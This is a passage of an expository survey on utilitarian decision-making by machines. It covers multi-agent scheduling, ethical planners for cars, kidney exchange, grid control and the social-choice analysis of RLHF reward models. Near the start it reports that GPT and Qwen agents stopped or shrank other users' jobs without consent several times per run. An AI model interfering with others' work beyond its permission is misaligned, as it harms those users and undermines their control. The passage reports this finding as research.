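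In the first setting, four to sixteen researchers each had jobs of varying importance, and the budget couldn't cover all the jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

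Agents in larger teams often waited for someone else to act. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the total might encourage the interference.

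Each agent had its own user's goal and no built-in shared goal, so these results are weak evidence of how a team of utilitarian agents would perform. But conflicting aims don't explain all of the loss. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams, while every user kept a separate agent. When the leader had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single coordinator.

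More communication wasn't always better. In the clinic, agents could read shared notes and had to move routine appointments to book urgent patients. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and in 69.5% with them. Many agents that failed had all the relevant facts but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The messaging team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. The coordinator succeeded in 84.3% of cases without those instructions.

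## Machines built to weigh expected harm and benefit

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote one of the first programs to carry out Bentham's arithmetic, and named it Jeremy after him. The user lists the possible acts and the people each act would affect. For every person and act, the user enters how intense the pleasure or displeasure would be (from −2 to 2), how many days it would last and how probable it is. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the results for each act and recommends the act with the highest total.

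A nurse could ask Jeremy whether to move a patient to a quieter room. If the move gives the patient an 80% chance of five days of mild relief, that adds 1 × 5 × 0.8 = 4 to its score. If it gives her roommate a 50% chance of five days of mild loneliness, that adds −1 × 5 × 0.5 = −2.5. The move scores 1.5 and keeping the patient where she is scores 0, so Jeremy recommends the move.

The program allows each person only one possible effect per act, so it cannot represent an act that could either help or harm the same person. The scale is also crude. A day of the worst agony scores −2, so three days of mild pleasure for someone else outweigh it.

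Jeremy's builders argued that a machine could follow utilitarianism better than people do, because it does the arithmetic strictly, need not favour itself or its friends, and can prompt the user to consider more actions. But the user supplies every estimate, so any bias in those estimates carries over into the advice. The builders later preferred a theory with several duties, because act utilitarianism can sacrifice one person's rights and ignores what people deserve for their past conduct.

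Christopher Cloos's Utilibot, a 2005 design for a household robot, was meant to make its own estimates. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira et al., 2025) describes how Utilibot combines Bayesian networks with the actions and utilities of a Markov decision process (MDP). Utilibot finds a policy by policy iteration, which starts with any policy, calculates the value of each state under it, switches each state's action to the best one given those values, and repeats until no switch helps.

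Cloos's design replaces Jeremy's user with a model of the home, but someone still has to choose the utilities. Kolker and colleagues object that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. A designer could score a death at −100,000 instead, but would then have to defend treating 10,000 injuries as equally bad.

### A moral limit on the planner

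The Utilibot maximises a single utility function. In 2021 Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed keeping a machine's task separate from its morality. The machine's MDP describes only the task, such as getting through traffic quickly, and a moral principle ρ sorts policies into permitted and forbidden ones. The planner then solves

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π),

where V^π is the expected task reward under policy π. If the designers later raise the reward for speed, they can't accidentally outbid the moral principle, as they could if one reward covered both.

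Obeying the principle usually reduces the machine's task reward. The price of morality is the largest gap in task reward, across all states, between the best policy overall and the best permitted policy. For example, if a car needs three time steps to merge by pushing in and five by giving way, and the difference is no larger in any other state, the price is 2.

Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, added a utilitarian principle. It requires a list of everyone whose welfare counts, called the moral community. For each member, the planner needs the value of every state the member could be in, the probability of each state given the machine's own state, and the probability that an act by the machine will shift the member from one state to another. The planner then adds up each act's expected results for all the members. The principle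 permits an act if its total is within a tolerance τ of the highest, and the planner picks the permitted acts that best complete the task.

One test used a simulated road that narrows from two lanes to one. A car with right of way can continue or let another car in, and every car loses 1 point for each time step before it merges. The car always let others in when its tolerance was below 1.8 and never did when it was 3.8 or more. In between, its choice depended on the traffic. The price of morality didn't always fall as the tolerance rose, even when the car's policy changed.

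In this test the moral community included only the other vehicles, so the sum left out the car's own delay. With a tolerance of zero, the car is therefore closer to Gips's altruist, who gives himself a weight of 0, than to his utilitarian. It would hold up its own passengers for ten minutes to save the other drivers one minute in total.

Nashed and colleagues compared this with a version of the Golden Rule, which forbids any act that lowers any one member's expected value by more than the tolerance. When they added a risk of accidents, no policy passed this test with a tolerance below 0.5, so the planner returned nothing. They count this as an advantage, because it makes engineers reconsider whether to use the machine. The utilitarian principle always permits something, even if every option is terrible, because some act has the highest total.

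The utilitarian car's behaviour depended heavily on its predictions. When the researchers replaced its estimates of how its moves affect others with uniform probabilities, it never gave way, whatever the tolerance. Making good predictions for everyone can also take a lot of computation. With four members and about 100 states each, the maximum is about 4.8 billion operations. The planner took less than a second because most transitions were impossible and it could skip them.

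### Would the decision look sound afterwards?

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, based on a procedure by Hansson, the philosopher of risk. The agent considers every way its choice could turn out and checks whether the decision would still look sound in hindsight. For example, someone who can either have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii should toss the coin. Even if they lose and get nothing, they can still say the chance was worth taking, whereas taking the apple means passing up a good chance of something far better.

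In the program, each possible outcome of an act provides an argument for that act. An outcome of a rival act defeats the argument if it is better according to some moral theory and the rival act already had better prospects under that theory when the agent chose. Kolker and colleagues applied this to an automated library system, using a consequentialist theory and a list of forbidden states, first separately and then together.

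The 2025 version plans several steps ahead. In its test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for a delivery or take some from the house of his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In the simplest version, waiting carries a 60% risk of death each hour, so Hal's chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes the insulin, the chances are 60% that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies and 10% that both die. If each death scores −10, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4.

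Suppose these are the only two policies and utilitarianism is the only theory. If Hal waits and dies, his decision looks mistaken, because taking the insulin had better prospects from the start and could have saved both of them. If he takes the insulin and both die, he still chose the policy with better prospects. The planner picks the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is 0.84 for waiting and 0 for taking the insulin.

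When a machine uses a single theory that ranks policies by expected utility, hypothetical retrospection always picks a policy with the highest expected utility. No one can fault that choice, because no alternative had a higher expected utility. A policy with lower expected utility can be faulted, because the best policy must have at least one possible outcome that is better than one of that policy's outcomes. Hypothetical retrospection can therefore lead to a different choice from maximizing expected utility only when the machine uses several theories or a theory of another kind.

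In a larger test, Kolker and colleagues divided 200 minutes into ten-minute steps, added a 20% chance that Hal gets caught, and let him leave money for Carla. They treated Hal's welfare and Carla's as two separate theories. When the two ranked equally, the planner chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against stealing at the same rank raised this to 0.237, but the planner still chose theft. When Carla's welfare had strict priority, the planner had Hal wait at home, where he would almost certainly die, because no benefit to him could justify any risk to her.

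These runs took less than a tenth of a second, with only 286 combinations of state and time. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Sharing risk on the road

A car changes other people's risks whenever it overtakes, but it hardly ever has to choose between killing one person and killing five. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner for ordinary choices like overtaking. At each time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories, estimates the risk each would create for every road user, follows the one that scores best and then plans again.

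Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, as a spread of probabilities around a most likely path, and the planner derives the collision probabilities from that. The harm depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, this change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

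where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The planner converts the change into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to US crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They calibrated H to the probability of at least a serious injury, so the planner doesn't need a value for how much worse death is than lifelong disability. The planner also ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

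A road user's risk R on a trajectory is the highest value of probability times harm at any moment along it. The planner combines these risks in four terms.

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | average of all R | Lower the overall risk |
| Equality, J_E | average difference in R between two road users | Spread the risk evenly |
| Worst-off, J_M | (largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1 | Avoid the most severe possible injury |
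| Responsibility, J_R | Σ rᵢRᵢ, with each rᵢ from 0 to just under 1 | Give less weight to those who cause the danger |

The risk cost is w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R, where the designers choose the weights w. The planner normally adds costs for discomfort and slow progress.

Only the first term is utilitarian, and the equality term can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose three road users each face a risk of 0.03 on one trajectory. On a second trajectory, one of them faces no risk and the other two still face 0.03, so it is better for one person and worse for nobody. With equal weights, the utilitarian and equality terms add up to 0.03 + 0 = 0.03 for the first trajectory and 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 for the second. If the worst possible injury is the same on both, the planner selects the first.

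The worst-off term ignores probability, so a fatal crash with a one-in-a-million chance of happening counts as much as a likely one. The exponent γ makes this term smaller because the harm H is below 1. With γ = 10, a harm of 0.5 counts as about 0.001.

The responsibility term gives less weight to people who break traffic rules, drive heavy vehicles or had more room to avoid the collision, such as a driver who runs into the car in front. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road because they know the car will stop. They admit the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

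They also say that the term never makes the planner try to increase a responsible person's risk. Their printed formula doesn't guarantee this, because it divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction. With four road users, a person's risk adds a quarter of its size to the average, so a responsibility of 0.5 would deduct more than the risk added. Dividing the deduction by the number of road users too would fix this.

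Before comparing costs, the planner rules out trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk. If every available trajectory exceeds this limit, it ignores comfort and progress and chooses the one with the lowest risk cost. This avoids the problem of the fire engine that can never leave the station. But the limit applies to each manoeuvre separately, so small risks can add up over many trips, as they do for the delivery drone.

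Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner's own risks were similar to the selfish planner's, but the risks to others were much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

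These figures are the planner's own estimates, so they mainly show that it minimises the quantity it was built to minimise. In the crashes that occurred in the simulations, the ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to other road users, though there were few crashes to compare. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

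### Protecting the person most at risk

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed applying the maximin rule to collisions involving self-driving cars. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each possible manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. Leben argued that self-interested people would agree to this rule behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

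Leben's rule can lead to many deaths. Suppose braking a car gives one person a 10% chance of survival and four others 99%, while swerving gives all five 11%. The rule makes the car swerve, because the lowest chance of survival is then 11% instead of 10%, although this raises the expected number of deaths from 0.94 to 4.45. If each death counts as a harm of 1, Geisslinger's planner brakes, because its total-risk and equality terms, weighted equally, add up to 0.54 for braking and 0.89 for swerving.

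### Later driving studies

The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), where Geisslinger's team developed the planner, announced it would test the software on the street with its research vehicle EDGAR. Related studies from 2025 and 2026 still used simulated or written scenarios.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used Geisslinger's terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning. The agent earns a reward for fast and smooth progress, with a separate limit on its expected ethical cost. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can't express this kind of objective in general. Since dangerous moments are rare, the training method replays them more often than ordinary ones.

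The agent learned in a simulator from traffic that Waymo had recorded in six US cities. Li and Okhrin report that it reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while still driving well. Its ethical cost treats all road users alike, but its reward deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. The reward also deducts 15 points for leaving the road.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A car may correctly calculate that it can safely overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in, but the other driver can't predict the manoeuvre. They also report a published objection that some of the planner's ethical principles can directly conflict.

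Their own planner estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do. It can minimise the car's risk, the others' risk or the average of the two. For a given number of road users, this average is proportional to the sum of the car's risk and everyone else's, so minimising it is the utilitarian choice, except that it leaves out collisions between other vehicles.

In 683 simulated scenarios, this collective version lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the selfish version, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version, which ignored the car's own risk, did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. As in Geisslinger's test, the other road users didn't react to the car. The researchers set the uncertainty of those road users by hand because models that predict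 it are still at an early stage.

Other researchers learn the measure of harm from people's judgements. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on two people's choices between pairs of responses to an imminent collision. The agent picked the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). In about half of the scenarios it sacrificed itself instead, a choice the two raters had favoured. The agent did much better without the human feedback.

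Two raters can't tell us what people in general want, and "fewest pedestrian casualties" isn't a full utilitarian standard, because it leaves out the car's passengers. But the result shows that an agent trained on moral judgements may not minimise casualties, even if its designers expect it to.

### Kidney exchange

Hospitals already use optimisation to decide who gets a kidney. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. If Ann's brother can donate to Ben and Ben's wife can donate to Ann, an exchange can arrange both transplants. Three pairs can form a cycle in the same way. Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a cycle at once, so no donor can back out after their own relative has received a kidney. A three-way exchange therefore needs six simultaneous operations, and longer cycles are rarely practical.

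If an exchange uses only two-way swaps, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the arrangement with the most transplants. With cycles of up to three, the problem is NP-hard. Exchanges solve it by integer programming, which optimises a sum whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible cycle c has a variable x_c, which is 1 if the operations go ahead and 0 if they don't. The program maximises

Σ w_c x_c,

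where w_c is the number of patients in the cycle, on condition that each pair is in at most one chosen cycle.

A kidney exchange with 1,000 patient-donor pairs could have more than 330 million three-way cycles. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm made it practical to find the best arrangement by having the program add cycles only as it needed them. Their method worked on simulated exchanges with about 10,000 patients. Real exchanges are smaller, and each pair is compatible with only some of the others.

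Often several arrangements produce the same number of transplants. Suppose Ben's wife could donate to either Ann or Cal, and Ann's donor and Cal's donor could each donate to Ben. Only one of the two swaps can happen, and each saves two patients. Committees have usually chosen the weights that decide such cases. In 2018 Rachel Freedman and colleagues published a way to derive the weights from ordinary people's judgements.

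The researchers first asked people which patient characteristics a hospital could acceptably consider. They then created eight patient profiles by combining age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy), and health (otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Participants chose between two of these patients at a time, and a statistical model turned the choices into a weight for each profile. If Ann is 30, Cal is 70, and they are otherwise alike, Ann's profile has the higher weight.

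The algorithm uses the weights only to choose among the arrangements that produce the most transplants. If the weights were part of the main sum, two patients with a weight of 1 each would outweigh three with a weight of 0.2 each, and the exchange would give up a transplant to favour the two.

In simulations, the weights made some groups of patients more likely to receive a kidney and others less likely. The exact values mattered little as long as the profiles were ranked in the same order. Because the weights only decide between equally large arrangements, people who disagree about how much age should matter may still accept the same algorithm.

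The weights are only partly utilitarian. People may rank a 30-year-old above a 70-year-old because the younger patient may gain more years of life from a kidney, but they may also rank heavy drinkers lower because they blame those patients for their illness. A utilitarian would consider past drinking only as a predictor of how well the transplant will work. The first stage is also only partly utilitarian, since it counts transplants rather than each patient's benefit.

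### Solar panels on a crowded grid

Control engineers face similar choices when they automate access to roads, water or electricity. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers choose their objectives using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. The designer first gives each person a cost function, then decides which conditions the social ranking must meet. If the ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity, a single continuous function of everyone's costs represents it, but the designer still has to choose that function.

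Their example is a group of homes whose solar panels together produce more power than the local grid can take. Suppose three homes can supply 2, 4 and 6 kilowatts, but the grid accepts only 9 in total.

| Rule | Power accepted from each home (kW) |
|---|---|
| Smallest total cut | Any division that adds up to 9 |
| Smallest maximum cut | 1, 3, 5 |
| Largest sum of logarithms of accepted power | 2, 3.5, 3.5 |

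The first rule could cut one home's supply by 3 kilowatts without cutting the others. The second cuts each home's supply by 1 kilowatt, which is half of the smallest producer's output. The third, called proportional fairness, does not cut that producer's supply. Engineers already use proportional fairness on the internet.

Hall and colleagues warn against minimising a measure of inequality such as the Gini index. If one option harms two people by 1 and 2 units and another harms them by 3 units each, minimising the index selects the second, although it leaves both people worse off. For the same reason, Geisslinger's equality term favours trajectories that distribute risk equally among people.

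A controller that makes repeated decisions can also compensate for the results of earlier ones. If only one of two identical homes can supply power each day, tossing a coin gives both the same chance, but one may lose every toss for a week. A controller that keeps a record can alternate between them. This is easier than Diamond's single-dose case, where no later decision can compensate the patient who loses the toss.

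Every rule in the table measures cost in kilowatts. Losing 1 kilowatt may matter much more to a poor household than to a rich one, so a utilitarian would need a different cost function. Hall and colleagues present their work as an introduction with many open problems. One is to show that guarantees for a single decision still hold when a controller acts repeatedly under uncertainty.

### Why these calculations are feasible

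Most of these machines weigh effects on only a few people. The main lane-merging test had four cars, the insulin case has two people, and a driving planner counts only the road users it detects nearby. Kidney exchange involves far more people, but each patient is in at most one of the chosen cycles, and the total effect is the sum of the effects of those cycles. The program therefore doesn't have to predict how thousands of people will affect one another.

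The designers also chose measures that most people can accept for the task, such as serious injuries, transplants or minutes of delay. The difficulty returns when a machine has to trade one of these for another. Geisslinger's planner adds weighted penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress, so its weights implicitly set how much danger to a cyclist it will accept to save the passenger a minute. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to public debate and further research.

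Short horizons make prediction easier. Tolksdorf's planner plans two seconds ahead, and a kidney exchange can match the pairs now on its list without predicting who will join next month. But later effects can still matter. A donor with blood type O can give to patients of any blood type. An exchange that maximises only today's transplants may match that donor with a type A patient and leave a future type O patient without a match.

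## Adding up recorded human preferences to train a machine

The designers of kidney exchanges and driving planners decide what their machines should count, but nobody can list everything that makes one chatbot's answer better than another's. Companies that train language models therefore ask people to compare answers and infer a score from their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and points out that it adds up people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it to.

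### From choices to a reward

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. After many annotators have done this for many prompts, a program looks for a reward r, a number for each answer, that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people pick A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A reward difference of 0 predicts that half of them pick A, a difference of 1 predicts 73%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the choices show only differences in reward, since adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction. A neural network computes the reward, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

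The company then trains the language model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, the model would give each answer y with a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where p₀(y) is the answer's original probability and β sets how hard the training pushes.

### Does the reward equal average utility?

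Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A by 3 units of utility and 40% prefer answer B by 10. On average, A is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2 units compared with B, so a utilitarian would train the model to give B.

If each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, A's supporters pick A 95.3% of the time and B's supporters almost never do. A therefore wins 0.6 × 95.3%, or about 57%, of comparisons. The program fits a single reward to everyone's choices, and to predict that 57%, it must make A's reward 0.29 higher than B's. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A 57% of the time with β = 1 and 95% with β = 10.

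The fit is wrong because a stronger preference appears in the data only as more consistent choices. Someone who prefers B by 10 units already picks it 99.995% of the time, so a preference of 1,000 units would look the same. If we divide all the strengths by ten, to 0.3 and 1, people choose less consistently, A wins only 45% of comparisons, and the fitted reward correctly favours B. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this as learning preference strength implicitly from labels that mainly record order.

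Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help. If everyone preferred A by 0.29 units, A would also win 57% of comparisons, but then A would be the better answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that anonymous comparisons can't identify average utility unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the strength of the preference.

The example also assumes that one person's unit equals another's. In the Bradley–Terry model, a unit is the gap between two answers' scores at which a person picks their preferred answer 73% of the time. Adding these units treats people who choose with equal consistency as if they care equally, so an annotator who cares a great deal but reads carelessly counts as nearly indifferent.

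In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much average utility a training method can lose. They put all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them by a factor s before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so a larger s makes choices more consistent. If each person makes one comparison and s is large, no method can guarantee more than about 2/s of the best possible average, or a fifth when s is 10. RLHF can't guarantee more than about half of that. When the model must also stay close to its original behaviour, RLHF's worst-case result gets exponentially worse as s grows.

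Nash learning from human feedback achieves the 2/s guarantee, which is the best possible in the worst case. It trains a model towards the equilibrium of a game between two models, each rewarded for giving the answer that people prefer to the other's. The method would still choose A in the 60:40 example, because A wins most comparisons. If utilities are rescaled so that everyone's less preferred answer gets 0, and the preferred answer gets 0.3 from people who prefer A and 1 from people who prefer B, then A has an average utility of 0.18 and B has 0.4. Choosing A therefore achieves 45% of the best average.

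### What the reward measures instead

When there are many possible answers, the fitted reward ranks each answer by how often it beats a randomly chosen rival, provided that the program can assign any number to any answer. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The ranking follows because raising an answer's reward raises the share of comparisons the model predicts it will win, and the best fit makes every answer's predicted share equal to its actual share. An answer that wins more often must therefore have a higher reward.

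The ranking then depends on which rival answers are in the data. Suppose the 60% who prefer A and the 40% who prefer B now choose without error, and someone adds a clumsier wording of B that everyone likes slightly less than the original. A beats each version of B 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats its clumsy copy, so it averages 70% and now gets a higher reward than A. B has the higher average utility, but it overtook A for a reason unrelated to how strongly anyone prefers it. This is a practical concern because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone must then define how close two answers are.

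Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters score all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which violates the Pareto condition. For example, if a model could score answers only by length, and annotators usually preferred longer ones, it would score a padded answer above a concise one that everybody preferred.

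### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the average by changing how the program fits the reward. They show that, for data with a bell-shaped distribution, the standard method computes a weighted average of people's utilities that gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable. The weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person picks a given answer. In the 60:40 example, p(1 − p) is 0.045 for A's supporters and 0.00005 for B's, so B's supporters get almost no weight even though their preferences are stronger.

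The standard method penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The sign estimator counts every wrong prediction as one error and searches for the reward with the fewest, which favours rewards that agree with the majority on each pair. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, and Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

Following the majority gives the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that utilities a given amount above it are as common as utilities the same amount below. The 60:40 example is lopsided, and the sign estimator also ranks A first there. The estimator even fails in the example Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, where 70% prefer one option by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by far more. The first option wins just over 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first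 too.

Symmetry may be a fair approximation when people differ in many small ways. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini played 200 personas built from interviews with real people and compared 43,834 pairs of answers. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° with the standard method to 41°, and disagreement with the average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%. The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. When the researchers made them differ more from one another, disagreement rose to 18% with the standard method and 11% with the sign estimator.

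Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the target. But Harsanyi's utilities describe preferences between lotteries, while theirs describe how consistently people choose between answers and, as they acknowledge in a footnote, concern outcomes that are certain. The theorem supports their average only if the two ways of measuring utility agree.

Recording how long people take to choose could provide the missing information about how strong their preferences are. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the options differ more in utility. In this model, B's supporters in the 60:40 example would answer about three times as fast as A's. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices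 and response times together reveal the average utility, even if people are anonymous and each makes only one choice.

The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold. If B's supporters are hastier, the method will overestimate how strongly they prefer B. The datasets that companies use to train language models don't usually record response times, so the researchers tested the method on simulated data and on an earlier experiment about choices between money now and money later.

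### Alignment as linear optimisation

If a company knows who made each choice, it can estimate each person's utilities separately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining these utilities is then mathematically simple if everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same fixed features of an option and the designers know which questions the machine will face.

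For each question z, let α_z be the difference in features between the two options and p_z the probability that the machine picks the first. The machine's *impact* is

ψ = average over all questions of (p_z − ½) × α_z.

If θₙ is the list of weights that person n puts on the features, that person's welfare is θₙ · ψ, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of ψ. Welfare is measured relative to a machine that tosses a coin for every question. The possible impacts form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Maximising total welfare therefore means maximising a linear function over this shape. Limiting how much anyone may lose cuts off part of the shape with another flat face. For a finite list of questions, linear programming solves such problems in polynomial time.

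Suppose a machine faces two questions equally often. On the first, Ann prefers option 1 by 4 units and Ben prefers option 2 by 2. On the second, both prefer option 1 by 1. Always picking option 1 gives the highest total, but on average it leaves Ann 1.25 units better off than coin tosses would and Ben 0.25 worse off. If the designers require that nobody do worse than with coin tosses, the best machine picks option 1 on the first question only 75% of the time. Ann then gains 0.75 and Ben 0, so protecting Ben lowers the total from 1 to 0.75. This machine acts as if it counted Ben's welfare twice. In general, the best machine under such a limit gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Designers can set the same kind of limit for groups.

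The framework also shows that, if the questions in training and in use are the same, RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as a machine that picks a random annotator for each question and answers as that person would. This is close to the averaging of choices that Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey proposed, and strong preferences again count no more than weak ones. RLHF removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. Ben can get his way on the first question by claiming to prefer option 2 by 5 units if the machine adds up reported utilities, but he gains nothing by overstating how much he cares if it copies a random person. However, total welfare can then be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

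Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their methods on data about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language-model answers. Some of the 2,387 annotators who supplied the language-model data fared worse than they would have with coin tosses, whether the machine maximised total welfare, used RLHF or copied randomly chosen people. Limits on harm kept anyone from falling below the chosen level but reduced average welfare, mostly because of the protection given to a few people. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in their strength, so copying randomly chosen people lost only a limited part of total welfare.

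The guarantees depend on the quality of the features. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced the language-model answers to 15 features and do not claim that 15 are enough. They also estimated utilities from how consistently each person chose, which does not solve the problem of the common unit. In the kidney and trolley tests, "welfare" has an odd meaning because the participants were judging what should happen to other people. A machine that maximises the total in these tests satisfies the participants, which may have little to do with how well those people fare.

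### Asking about goals for heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two results for the whole American system was better. Earlier studies of organ allocation, including the work on kidney exchange, had asked which of two patients should come first. In the new study, one option might have 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants. A computer then searched for the allocation policy that best achieved the results people wanted.

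The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of six objectives. They proved that without such structure, the information needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. With it, each of 26 volunteers from academic communities had to answer about 40 questions. The fitted utilities predicted 76% of the volunteers' answers to ten new questions, or 80% excluding questions that a volunteer called too close to decide. On average, the volunteers put 37% of the weight on years of life gained, 28% on survival while waiting and 4% on the distance a heart travels.

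The next table compares three policies in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. The last row gives each policy's score as a share of what a planner who knew the future could have achieved.

| Result | Current policy | Maximise life years only | Policy based on volunteers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
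| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement over the current policy comes from maximising life years, which needs no survey. The volunteers' weights matter mainly for patients in disadvantaged communities and those who are hard to match. The twenty-six academics who volunteered also can't represent patients or the public, and the simulation measures success by the volunteers' own weights.

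Before averaging, the researchers scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, so everyone had an equal say however strongly they felt. Peitler and Schlag give an example in which this kind of rescaling reverses a decision. A seller charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. A single price would lower the students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the sum in dollars would rise. If each group's benefit is instead measured on a scale from 0 (it buys nothing) to 1 (the goods are free), a single price lowers the students' benefit from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the rescaled sum is higher under separate prices.

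Peitler and Schlag also use an example from Sen that applies to all pairwise training data. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two. Similarly, an annotator may think that a chatbot should refuse a risky request only if it can't give a safe partial answer. An annotator who is shown only a refusal and a full answer can't express that condition.

### Do trained models have utility functions of their own?

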